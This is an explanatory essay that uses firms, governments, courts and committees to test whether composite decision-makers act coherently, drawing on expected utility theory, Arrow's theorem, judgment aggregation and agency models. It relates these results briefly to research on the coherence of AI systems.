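# Firms, states and bureaucracies as tests of whether composite optimizers act coherently

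## What it means for an organization to act as one agent

Firms, governments, courts and committees are composite agents, meaning decision-making bodies whose parts are themselves decision-makers. People often speak of them as single persons, saying that a company wants a market or a country fears its neighbor, and much of economics and international relations builds on the same simplification. Whether it holds is partly an empirical question, because a body that chose as one agent would leave a recognizable pattern in its budgets, prices, votes and verdicts. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, defines that pattern precisely.

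### Expected utility and its axioms

An expected-utility maximizer chooses as if each outcome O had a fixed numerical value, its utility u(O), and always takes the option with the highest expected utility. If an option leads to outcome O₁ with probability p₁, to O₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its expected utility is p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + ….

An agent's utilities come from its choices. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveler likes Cardiff best, Amsterdam least and Bangkok somewhere between. On a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 if the traveler is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. The theory requires only that an agent choose as if it had such numbers in mind, which is why it can apply to a ministry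 as well as to a traveler.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries can be represented as maximizing expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that the decision-maker can rank any two options, with ties allowed. Transitivity requires that anyone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A. Independence requires that mixing the same chance of some third outcome into two options doesn't change the preference between them. Continuity rules out an outcome so terrible that no prize could make up for even the tiniest risk of it.

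Leonard Savage extended the result in 1954 to situations in which nobody supplies the probabilities. In those situations, a coherent decision-maker needs one set of beliefs as well as one set of values. If a firm's sales office plans for a boom while its factory plans for a slump in the same year, the firm lacks a single set of beliefs, even if both want only profit.

The usual argument for transitive preferences is the money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a job candidate in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. The candidate prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each change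 of contract. After three changes, the candidate has the original offer again and has lost $60, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

A candidate who foresaw the whole sequence of offers would stop partway and avoid the loss. Gustafsson therefore builds a version in which the payment comes first. The dean offers to leave the full professorship in place for a small fee. If the candidate refuses, further offers follow, and the candidate can foresee ending up with the associate post, which is worse than paying the fee and keeping the full professorship. So the candidate pays, even though turning down every offer would have kept the same job for free.

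Not every departure from the axioms causes this kind of loss. The encyclopedia entry questions whether rationality requires anyone to rank two more literate people against two more people who live to sixty, though government budgets often force such comparisons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a reply to the money-pump argument for completeness, which is that a decision-maker with gaps in its rankings can avoid being exploited if it never accepts an option worse than one it has already turned down. A committee that cannot rank two projects therefore need not lose money, even though it is not an expected-utility maximizer.

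People who seem sensible often violate independence. The best-known example is from the French economist Maurice Allais. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of 100 tickets. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. But they also prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets to $2,400 on 34, with nothing on the rest. No utilities fit both choices, because the first implies that 34·u($2,400) exceeds 33·u($2,500) + u($0) and the second implies the reverse. An organization that shows this pattern may be no less coherent than its members.

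Describing outcomes more finely can still make almost any behavior count as coherent. If the job candidate values "a full professorship after two changes of contract" more than "a full professorship", the cycle disappears. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that, with fine enough descriptions, even a system that does nothing maximizes some utility function. Gustafsson prevents this by treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference.

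Tests on real organizations need a cruder version of that rule. The tester chooses ordinary outcomes in advance, such as money earned or lives saved, and checks whether the organization's choices fit one set of values over those outcomes. An organization may fail because it cares about something the tester left out, and anyone who reports a failure has to consider that possibility.

### Consistency, fidelity and effectiveness

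The axioms concern consistency, meaning whether an organization's choices fit together, whatever goal they serve. People who complain about organizations often mean something else, perhaps that the choices do not serve the official goal, such as profit (a failure of fidelity), or that the organization gets little done (a lack of effectiveness).

A firm can lack coherence, fidelity or effectiveness and still have the other two. Suppose a manufacturer has two divisions whose managers all honestly pursue profit. One division approves any project that promises a return of 8 percent, while the other rejects equally risky projects that promise less than 20. The firm may be very rich, and nobody in it is chasing a private goal, but its choices are incoherent because it would earn more by moving money from the first division to the second. A firm lacks fidelity if one chief executive makes every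 decision and cares only about the company's size. It may buy up rivals year after year and grow enormous without ever contradicting itself, but its owners would have been better off with a smaller company. A village bakery lacks effectiveness if its owner takes every profitable opportunity and still earns little because the village is small.

Fidelity and consistency are harder to separate at the extreme. A firm that earned every dollar available to it would also have to be consistent, because using two different hurdle rates forgoes profit. Fidelity is best understood as concerning what an organization's choices aim at, and it comes in degrees.

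Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for AI in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the errors into bias, where a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance, where its answers scatter. Bias is close to a failure of fidelity, and variance to a failure of consistency. The share of error that comes from variance can rise while total error falls, so a system may become more effective while becoming, in this sense, less coherent. The parallel with organizations is loose because the measure captures randomness across repeated attempts by one system, whereas two departments can each be perfectly predictable and still work against each other.

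### Two prices for the same thing

An outsider cannot inspect an organization's values but can often see how much it is willing to pay for things, even when nobody states the amount. If two parts of the organization are willing to pay different amounts for the same thing, the organization is acting incoherently.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) shows why coherence matters using a hospital administrator who has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as possible. The options range from $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses, which saves an expected 100 lives, to a $1 million liver transplant that saves one. Unless the administrator's choices fit a single price per life, funding every option that costs less per life saved and refusing every option that costs more, someone could reallocate the same money and save more people.

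The same reasoning applies to two departments of one government. Suppose Department A saves lives at $1 million each and Department B at $50 million each. If the government moves $50 million from B to A, B saves one fewer person and A saves 50 more, assuming its rate holds. The government saves 49 more people for the same total spending.

The gap also amounts to a money pump. Department A would give up a safety measure that saves one life for $2 million, because it can save two lives with that money. Department B would pay $49 million for the same measure. A contractor who bought it from A and sold it to B would leave the government with the same measure and $47 million less.

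A's rate may not hold, because A may already have used up its cheap projects. If A spends an average of $1 million per life saved but the next life would cost $60 million, the transfer does harm. The transfer should be judged by what the next dollar buys in each place, which is harder to observe than an average. Large projects also complicate the comparison. In Yudkowsky's example, the administrator has to pass up a $200 million program that would save 100,000 lives, at $2,000 per life, because the budget is only $100 million.

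Acting as one agent also doesn't require counting every life equally. An administrator might weigh one child as heavily as five people in their seventies, as long as that ratio stays the same from ward to ward. Suppose the administrator gives up eight elderly patients to save two children in one ward, then elsewhere gives up one child to save two elderly patients and another child to save three. The same number of children survive as if the administrator had made none of these trades, but three more elderly patients die. Yudkowsky makes the point with apples and oranges, and it holds for any goods: inconsistent rates of exchange can leave an organization with less of one thing and no more of anything else.

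Judging whether an organization acts coherently requires deciding where the agent begins and ends. If a legislature fixed two departments' budgets and forbade transfers between them, each department may be spending its own money as well as anyone could. The waste then reflects incoherence in the larger body that includes the legislature.

### The firm and the state as single actors

Economists have never settled where a firm's boundaries lie. Hart (2011), in *Thinking about the Firm*, observes that individuals may be infinitely complicated but at least we know where their boundaries are, while the question "what is a firm?" rarely gets a satisfactory answer. Most textbooks pass over the difficulty and treat the firm as a technology for turning inputs into outputs, run by a manager who acts for the owners, all of whom want the highest possible profit.

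That unanimity matters a great deal, because owners who agree have no conflicting preferences to combine. It follows from the textbook assumptions of perfect competition and complete markets, under which higher profits make each owner wealthier and so able to buy more of whatever they like. Without perfect competition, it needs a further condition, such as each owner consuming only a negligible amount of what the firm sells. An owner who bought much of the product might prefer lower prices to higher profits.

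Hart calls this picture of the firm as a profit maximizer a very useful caricature. Economists use it to work out how firms' production responds to prices and taxes, and to study how rivals behave toward each other. It explains little about executive pay, how firms raise money, or how large companies organize themselves. Once managers have goals of their own, such as an easy life, perks or an empire, and can hide some of what they do, the firm no longer maximizes profit. This is primarily a failure of fidelity, and the firm's choices might still be consistent with some other goal. Defenders of the textbook model often add that competition drives out companies that stray too far from maximizing profit.

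The counterpart in the study of foreign policy is the unitary actor assumption, which treats a state as a single decision-maker with its own goals and beliefs. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, found it so widespread that few analysts noticed they were making it. As he describes it, the nation has one set of goals (equivalent to a single utility function), one set of perceived alternatives, and one estimate of each alternative's consequences. Analysts who make this assumption explain why the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba by finding an objective that would have made the decision reasonable. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, both specialists on the Soviet Union, reasoned this way. They rejected the idea that Moscow merely wanted to probe American intentions, since a probe would not have needed the more expensive and more visible intermediate-range missiles.

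Explaining an organization's action by its goal is empty unless the explanation is checked against the details of the action. An analyst who may assign any goal can make any action look reasonable. The same problem arises with finely described outcomes. Allison compares the analyst to someone who sees only the moves of a chess game on a screen. The observer would naturally assume that one player is trying to win. After several games, though, the moves might suggest a loose alliance in which each member moves its own pieces by routine, or several players who bargain over each move. Under bargaining, a rook's move might contribute to the loss of a knight on the same side and gain nothing except a better position for the rook. The observer needs enough games and an independent idea of what counts as winning to tell these possibilities apart.

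AI researchers care about such questions because some arguments about the dangers of AI assume coherence. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, researchers on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values, have traditionally expected advanced systems to behave as expected-utility maximizers. Hägele and colleagues point out that the feared scenario of a very capable system pursuing the wrong goal assumes that the system remains a coherent optimizer over a long horizon. Results for single language models are mixed. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), one fitted ranking per model and topic predicted about 94 percent of held-out choices across seven models. But in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found large and persistent inconsistencies when six models put numbers on a person's preferences,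 and *Incoherent Values?* (2026) found less coherence than earlier work had reported. Firms and states offer another kind of evidence because they are capable systems that already exist and are made up of many decision-makers, often under strong pressure to perform.

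## Theorems on combining members' preferences and judgments

A composite agent can be incoherent even when all its members are coherent, sensible, unselfish and well informed. The cause can lie entirely in the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns members' preferences or judgments into those of the group. Economists and philosophers have worked out which rules can fail and what a group must give up to guarantee coherence.

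### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Suppose three directors must choose between building a factory (A), buying a rival (B) and paying the cash out to the owners (C). The first director ranks the plans A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each ranking is transitive. But if the board votes on two plans at a time, the first and third directors choose A over B, the first and second choose B over C, and the second and third choose C over A. This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Whichever plan the board holds, a majority would pay a little to swap it for another, so the board is open to a money pump.

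The result also depends on the order of voting. If the board first votes between A and B and then between the winner and C, it chooses C. If it starts with B and C, it chooses A, so whoever sets the agenda can decide the result.

Voting on pairs is only one possible rule, and in 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their now standard form. The rule must work for any combination of members' rankings (unrestricted domain). It must always produce a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle (social ordering). If every member strictly prefers one option to another, the group must too (weak Pareto). No member can be a dictator, whose strict preferences the group always shares whatever the others think (nondictatorship). The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how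 the members rank those two against each other (independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is unrelated to the independence axiom of expected utility theory). Arrow proved that with three or more options no rule meets all five conditions.

In *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Geanakoplos (2005) shows where the dictator comes from. If a rule meets the other four conditions and every director ranks B either first or last, the group must also rank B first or last, even if the directors are evenly split. Otherwise, it would rank some option A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as some other option C. Every director could then move C above A without changing how they compare B with either, because B is at one end of each list. By independence, the group would keep both rankings, so by transitivity it would rank A at least as high as C. But every director now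 prefers C to A, so the group must too, which is a contradiction.

Next, suppose every director ranks B last, so the group does too, and the directors then move B to the top of their lists one by one. Once all have moved it, the group must rank B first. One director's move must therefore change B's place in the group's ranking, and since B cannot be ranked in the middle, that move takes it from last to first. This director is called the pivot.

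The pivot decides how the group ranks A against C. Suppose the pivot ranks A above B above C, while the other directors leave B where it was and rank A and C however they like. Every director now compares A with B as they did just before the pivot's move, when the group had B at the bottom, so the group prefers A to B. Every director compares B with C as they did just after the move, when the group had B at the top, so the group prefers B to C. The group therefore prefers A to C, even if everyone except the pivot prefers C to A. A further step shows that the pivot also decides pairs that include B.

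The argument works because independence requires the group to decide between each pair of options separately, while transitivity requires those decisions to form a consistent ranking. This is guaranteed if the decisions all come from one person's ranking, but not if they come from several people's.

The directors could drop independence by giving each plan two points for a first place and one for a second, a method Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. In the example, all three plans would tie, and the cycle would disappear. But a director could then help a favorite plan by insincerely ranking its strongest competitor last.

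James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow was demanding that groups have a kind of rationality that belongs to individuals. Arrow answered that transitivity makes a group's final choice independent of the path taken to it. Weakening the transitivity requirement slightly doesn't help much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Gibbard showed that if only the group's strict preferences have to be transitive, not its indifferences, the rules that meet Arrow's other conditions all give power to a set of oligarchs. The group prefers one option to another whenever all the oligarchs do, and any one of them can block a group preference.

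### Verdicts that contradict their own reasons

Organizations also have to make judgments about facts, and voting on these can fail in a similar way. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to the problem in their 1986 work on courts. Suppose the law makes a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it, and three judges vote as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
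|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In what lawyers call the doctrinal paradox, each judge applies the law correctly, but the court accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, pointed out that any body that has to give reasons for its decisions can reach inconsistent majority judgments. They had in mind promotion committees, companies bound by policies that their shareholders have endorsed, and governments bound by party programs. The questions need not come up together. In one of their examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defense spending, then has to decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. If it can afford either measure alone but needs the cuts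 to afford both, majorities may support the tax cut and the defense spending but oppose the cuts, even though every member's own plan is affordable.

List and Pettit proved that the problem also affects rules other than majority voting. Suppose the agenda contains two independent propositions, the claim that both are true, and the negations of all three. Suppose also that each member's judgments are complete (for every proposition on the agenda, the member accepts either it or its negation), free of contradiction, and deductively closed (the member also accepts whatever follows, if it is on the agenda). Then no rule can give the group judgments with the same three properties while meeting three conditions. Universal domain requires the rule to work for every combination of such members. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same if two members exchange opinions. Systematicity requires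 the group's verdict on each proposition to depend only on the members' verdicts on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The three judges show why. Two accept that there was a valid contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that there was not both a valid contract and a breach. Under anonymity and systematicity, propositions with equal numbers of supporters must get the same verdict. If the court accepts all three propositions, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness forces it to accept that there was both a contract and a breach while refusing to accept either one, which violates deductive closure. The argument does not depend on the share of votes a proposition needs, so raising the threshold from a majority to two-thirds or to unanimity does not solve the problem.

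Majority cycles are a special case of inconsistent group judgments. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, treats "A is better than B" as a proposition like any other. A board with a cycle accepts that A is better than B and that B is better than C, but denies that A is better than C. List also reports later theorems that do not require anonymity. For agendas like the court's, these theorems allow little besides dictatorship.

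According to List, majority voting can produce contradictions if and only if the agenda includes three or more propositions that cannot all be true together, although any smaller selection of them could be. An organization whose decisions were unrelated could therefore put everything to a vote and never contradict itself. Few organizations are like that, because a shared budget connects almost all their decisions.

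### Weighted sums and conflicting beliefs

Arrow's framework uses only rankings, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. A group that considers how strongly its members feel can do much better. In 1955 John Harsanyi studied the case where the group and its members all maximize expected utility and agree on the probabilities. He proved that if the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs.

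Under expected utility, the value of a fair coin toss between two options is exactly halfway between the values of the options. This must hold for the group as well as for each member. If the group's valuation also depends only on the members' valuations, it must be a sum of theirs with fixed weights.

Such a group's preferences have no cycles. Suppose the directors have the same rankings that produced the cycle, and the first values A, B and C at 1, 0.8 and 0, the second at 0, 1 and 0.5, and the third at 0.4, 0 and 1. With equal weights the totals are 1.4 for A, 1.8 for B and 1.5 for C, so the board buys the rival. But Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, and a director who expects the board to add up reported utilities has a reason to exaggerate.

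The theorem also requires shared beliefs. A group whose members hold different beliefs can still act coherently by averaging their probabilities, adding up their utilities and maximizing the expected total. List notes that any weighted average of coherent probabilities is itself coherent. But such a group would sometimes reject an option that every member prefers.

In 2004 Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler illustrated this with two gentlemen who both want to fight a duel because each is at least 85 percent sure of winning. Suppose each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing at −5. A man who is 85 percent sure of winning expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, so he prefers to fight. But one man will gain 1 and the other will lose 5, so a group that weighs their interests equally must value the duel at −4, whoever it expects to win. It could prefer the duel, as both men do, only if it gave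 one man's interests more than five times the weight of the other's and was confident that the favored man would win.

Two managers may both back a joint venture because each expects to end up in control of it. Mongin (2017) calls such agreement "spurious unanimity" and argues that a group should not feel bound by it.

As the duel illustrates, expected utility and respect for unanimity come into conflict when members differ in both beliefs and values, a general result that Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979. Mongin found in 1995 that, in Savage's version of the theory, fairly weak unanimity conditions lead to dictatorship. A group can meet a stronger condition only if its members have identical probabilities or identical utilities.

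Billot and Vergopoulos (2014) describe the drawbacks of the two obvious remedies. A group that relaxes Savage's axioms may make inconsistent decisions, while one that relaxes the unanimity condition may overrule a preference that all its members share. A head office faces the same choice when its sales and production managers hold different forecasts. If it imposes a single forecast, the firm's plans will be consistent, but the head office will sometimes reject a plan that both managers wanted.

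### Members who differ in patience

Members who disagree only about how long to wait can still make inconsistent choices as a group. Economists describe patience by a discount factor, the number by which a person multiplies the value of a payoff for each period of delay. Suppose two partners in a firm have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and they choose by adding up their valuations with equal weight. They prefer 1 unit now to 1.25 units a period later, but when both dates are ten periods further off, they prefer the 1.25 units.

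| | 1 unit at the earlier date | 1.25 units one period later |
|---|---|---|
| From now: patient partner | 1.000 | 1.125 |
| From now: impatient partner | 1.000 | 0.625 |
| From now: total | 2.000 | 1.750 |
| Ten periods off: patient partner | 0.3487 | 0.3923 |
| Ten periods off: impatient partner | 0.0010 | 0.0006 |
| Ten periods off: total | 0.3497 | 0.3929 |

The firm takes 1 unit now, but for the distant dates it prefers to wait for 1.25. The patient partner always wants to wait and the impatient one never does. If the partners still have equal weight when the ten periods have passed, the firm will be time-inconsistent, dropping its plan and taking the 1 unit even though it has learned nothing new.

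The reversal happens because the impatient partner cares so little about anything ten periods away that the patient partner in effect decides. The firm behaves as if its discount factor were 0.70 between now and the next period, and about 0.90 ten periods out. Jackson and Yariv (2011) proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that any such weighted sum is biased toward the present when members share a utility function but differ in patience.

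If the firm used the average discount factor of 0.7, it would take the 1 unit in both cases and never reverse itself, but it would reject some projects that both partners want. Suppose a project brings in 48 now, costs 140 in the next period and brings in 100 in the period after that. The patient partner values it at 48 − 126 + 81 = 3 and the impatient one at 48 − 70 + 25 = 3. At a discount factor of 0.7 it is worth 48 − 98 + 49 = −1, so the firm rejects it. Jackson and Yariv showed how to construct such a case for any group discount factor that no member has. Their main theorem follows from this. If members all have different discount factors, a smooth group utility function that respects unanimity and is time consistent must be that of a single member.

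Combining members' discount factors is similar to combining their beliefs, with dates corresponding to uncertain events and discount factors to probabilities. In both cases, a compromise between members can displease all of them.

In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal (2018) replied that Jackson and Yariv had conflated separate properties. Preferences are time consistent if the plan that is best today is still the best one to continue tomorrow. They are time invariant if the group ranks possible futures the same way at every date, so that it looks ahead from 2036 as it did from 2026. A group whose members differ in patience cannot have both properties without a dictator, but it can be time consistent if it gives up time invariance.

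To do so, it must let the members' weights shift so that each member's weight after t periods is proportional to their starting weight times their discount factor raised to the power t. After ten periods the patient partner would hold about 99.7 percent of the weight. Waiting for 1.25 would then be worth about 1.12 to the firm, compared with 1 for taking the money at once, so it would keep to its plan.

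Whether this is fair depends on the group. Millner and Heal imagine 60-year-old twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune and receive equal shares. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. A planner with time-invariant preferences who came back ten years later would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Millner and Heal think most people would object, and they find time consistency the more natural assumption for a fixed set of people. But if a country discovers oil and lets each generation decide how much to extract, they think time invariance describes its behavior better, because each decision will reflect the views of those then alive.

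Many firms and governments are closer to the oil country than to the twins. When directors and ministers leave, their successors get a full vote. Even a committee with a fixed membership usually gives everyone the same vote each year, regardless of how earlier decisions went. Jackson and Yariv's result still applies to such bodies unless a contract or a constitution holds them to their plans.

### Ways out and what they cost

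One way to avoid these results is for members to be sufficiently alike. Directors' preferences are single-peaked if they all care about a single quantity, such as the size of a budget, and each likes a proposal less the further it is from their own favorite. They can still disagree about how large the budget should be. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that an odd number of such voters cannot produce a majority cycle, and that the median voter's favorite wins. List and Pettit describe a similar condition for judgments. If the members can be lined up so that, for each proposition, all the supporters are on one side of all the opponents, an odd-numbered group will vote exactly as its middle member does. Discussion sometimes brings members' preferences closer to being single-peaked.

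However, the condition fails easily. Jackson and Yariv give an example in which the group's preferences cycle even though the directors differ only in patience, which might seem to place them in a line. The table adapts the example to three spending plans. The first director cares only about year 1, the second halves the value of money for each year of delay, and the third values money equally in every year.

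| Plan | Spending in years 1, 2 and 3 | Value to director 1 | Value to director 2 | Value to director 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 175 | 300 |
| Back-loaded | 101, 94, 106 | 101 | 174.5 | 301 |
| Front-loaded | 102, 94, 103 | 102 | 174.75 | 299 |

Directors 1 and 3 vote for the back-loaded plan over the level one. Directors 1 and 2 vote for the front-loaded plan over the back-loaded one, and directors 2 and 3 vote for the level plan over the front-loaded one. The median director does not prevail, even though the directors disagree only about patience.

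Putting one coherent person in charge always makes a group's decisions coherent. List and Pettit observe that many corporate bodies do this in a limited form, trusting their directors to keep the body from contradicting itself, though shareholders can revolt. The drawback is that the other members' wishes and knowledge may count for nothing.

Courts and committees can instead vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow. The three judges would then find the defendant liable. This gives up systematicity, because the votes on the conclusion no longer decide it, and it can commit a group to a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit imagine three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. All agree that they should do so if and only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these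 premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise passes by two votes to one, so premise-based voting commits them to making it.

The procedure also gives members a reason to vote strategically, as List shows with the court example. The judge who thinks there was a breach but no valid contract can prevent a finding of liability by voting that there was no breach. Members may also disagree about which questions are the premises, since a question that one member treats as a premise is often a conclusion for another.

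Requiring large majorities also prevents contradictions. In the court's case, accepting only what more than two-thirds of the judges support is enough. Any three majorities of that size share at least one judge, so the court could accept a contradictory set of three views only if at least one judge held all three. But the group will often reach no verdict, and List warns of stalemate in consensus bodies such as the UN Security Council.

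Unlike judges and ministers, shareholders can also use markets to undo a firm's decisions about timing. Suppose the partners with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 can both borrow and lend at 20 percent per period. The 1.25 units due next period are worth 1.25/1.2, or about 1.04, today. The impatient partner can borrow against them and have about 1.04 units now instead of 1, while the patient partner waits. Both therefore want the firm to wait. The firm chooses whatever has the highest present value at the market interest rate, and each owner then arranges the timing of their own spending. Economists call this Fisher separation, after Irving Fisher, who developed the idea in the early twentieth century. If people can also trade claims on every uncertain event, owners with different beliefs can agree too, because market prices determine which plan is worth most.

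This agreement depends on the markets. If the impatient partner could borrow only at 40 percent, the 1.25 units would be worth about 0.89 today, and that partner would again want the 1 unit now. Agreement also requires owners who are unaffected by the firm's prices, as the textbook model assumes, and who care about the firm only as a source of money.

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales challenged the assumption that owners want a company to make as much money as possible in a 2017 article, *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. If owners want a company to give to charity, it can pay them dividends and let them donate the money themselves. But suppose a factory earns an extra $1 million by polluting a river that would cost $3 million to clean. Owners who care about the river cannot repair the damage with their share of the profit, so they may prefer the company to earn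 less. Other owners may want the money. Hart and Zingales propose that shareholders vote on such questions, but votes among three or more policies can cycle.

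## Models of incentives and information inside firms

A firm with a single owner has no votes to combine, so the theorems on group choice don't apply to it. But the owner still has to act through employees, who have interests of their own and know things the owner doesn't. Economists ignored this for a long time. As Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explain in a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), economists mainly wanted to understand how markets produce so much order with nobody in charge. An orderly firm with a boss seemed to need no explanation. Later models start from the individuals inside the firm. Some imply that the firm will act inconsistently, and others imply that it will consistently pursue something other than profit.

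### Why firms exist

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase asked why anyone would set up a firm when prices can coordinate production. A worker who moves from one department to another usually does so because a manager orders it, not because pay has risen there. Coase answered that using a market has costs, since people have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employment contract replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

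One person directs Coase's firm, so it is close to a single decision-maker. But Coase thought that person might make more mistakes as the firm grew, especially if its operations were far apart or unlike each other. Labor and materials would then not always go where they were worth most, which is the same incoherence as two divisions using different hurdle rates. The firm stops growing when one more transaction would cost as much to organize inside as outside, so the market limits this kind of waste but doesn't eliminate it. If buying a part from a supplier takes $5 worth of haggling and paperwork, a firm that wastes $4 by making the part in the wrong plant still does better than one that buys it, as long as their other costs are the same.

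Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that a boss has no special authority. An employer who tells a worker which letter to type is like a customer who tells a grocer which brand of tuna to hand over, since either side can stop dealing with the other. They defined the firm by team production. When two people lift a crate into a truck, nobody can tell from the result how much each one lifted, so each can ease off at the other's expense. The team gains if someone watches, but the watcher might ease off too. They proposed letting the watcher hire, fire and keep whatever remains after everyone else is paid. The watcher is then the owner, and has every reason to pursue profit as far as watching allows.

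Large corporations have thousands of owners who each hold a small stake and do little to monitor managers. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) treated the owners as principals who delegate decisions to managers, their agents. They defined agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good behavior, and the residual loss, which is the value lost because the agent's decisions still differ from those best for the principal.

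Suppose a founder who runs a company sells 40 percent of the shares. A dollar spent on a grander office now costs the founder only 60 cents, so the founder starts to buy luxuries that are worth only 60 or 70 cents on the dollar. Investors who foresee this pay less for the shares, so the founder bears the loss and has a reason to accept auditors and restrictions. Jensen and Meckling concluded that such a firm will be worth less than it would be under a sole owner, however competitive its product market. Selling shares can still be worthwhile if the outside money brings in more than the agency costs.

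The founder in this example is coherent, always trading luxuries against profit at 60 cents on the dollar, so an outsider would see a firm that consistently pursues a mixture of the two. But Jensen and Meckling noted that agency costs arise at every level of management. If the founder gives up luxuries worth less than 60 cents for each dollar they cost the firm, while a division head with no shares gives up none voluntarily, the firm trades luxuries against profit at two different rates and is inconsistent.

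Jensen and Meckling also argued that a firm is a legal fiction that connects a set of contracts among individuals. They compared its behavior to that of the wheat market, which nobody thinks has intentions, because both result from the conflicting aims of individuals. This comparison doesn't show that firms are incoherent, since a process with no one in charge can still act as if it were maximizing something. In a competitive market where trades harm nobody else, for example, the quantity traded maximizes the total gains of buyers and sellers.

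Milgrom and Roberts observe that if people could write complete contracts at no cost, the parties would act as a single agent after signing, because they would have already agreed on the best action for every situation. Real contracts leave gaps because people cannot foresee everything, planning for remote possibilities is expensive, language is ambiguous, and a court cannot enforce terms that depend on facts only one side knows.

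### Paying for effort that nobody can see

An agent's effort is often hidden from the principal. In the standard model, the agent chooses effort e, and the principal sees only output, x = e + ε, where ε is luck with mean zero and variance σ². Effort costs the agent the equivalent of ce²/2 in money, so each extra unit is harder than the one before. The principal pays a fixed amount β plus a share α of output. The agent dislikes risk and values an uncertain income at its mean minus r/2 times its variance, where r measures how strong that dislike is. The contract is therefore worth αe + β − ce²/2 − rα²σ²/2 to the agent.

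The agent works until an extra unit of effort costs as much as it earns, which means that ce = α, or e = α/c. The fixed payment β only moves money from one party to the other, so the best contract is the one that maximizes their total surplus, e − ce²/2 − rα²σ²/2. Substituting α/c for e gives

α/c − α²/(2c) − rα²σ²/2,

which is highest when α = 1/(1 + rcσ²). Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the Nobel lecture of one of the model's inventors, draws out what this means. The share should be smaller if the agent is more averse to risk, if output is a noisier sign of effort, or if effort responds less to pay.

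The table shows the results when r = 2, c = 1 and σ² = 1, so that the best share is 1/3.

| Agent's pay | Effort (and average output) | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No share of output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-third of output | 1/3 | 1/18 | 1/9 | 1/6 |
| Two-thirds of output | 2/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 0 |
| All of output | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| Fixed wage, if the principal could observe effort | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

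Hidden effort reduces the surplus from 1/2 to 1/6. Of the 1/3 lost, 1/9 is the burden of risk on the agent. The other 2/9 is the net value of work that the agent doesn't do, which is a residual loss in Jensen and Meckling's sense.

The pair still acts coherently. They choose the same effort, and end up with the same surplus, as one person working alone whose cost of effort was 1 + rcσ² times as high, or three times as high here. To an outsider, the pair would look like an ordinary maximizer that was less productive than it might have been.

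The firm can appear inconsistent if we compare two managers and leave out the cost of risk. Suppose it also employs a manager whose output involves no luck. That manager should receive the full value of any extra output, and so works until another unit of effort costs 1, whereas the manager in the table stops when it costs 1/3. Counting only effort, the firm could save money by shifting work to the manager in the table. But that manager will work harder only for a larger share, which brings more risk, and once risk is included another unit of effort costs 1 for both managers.

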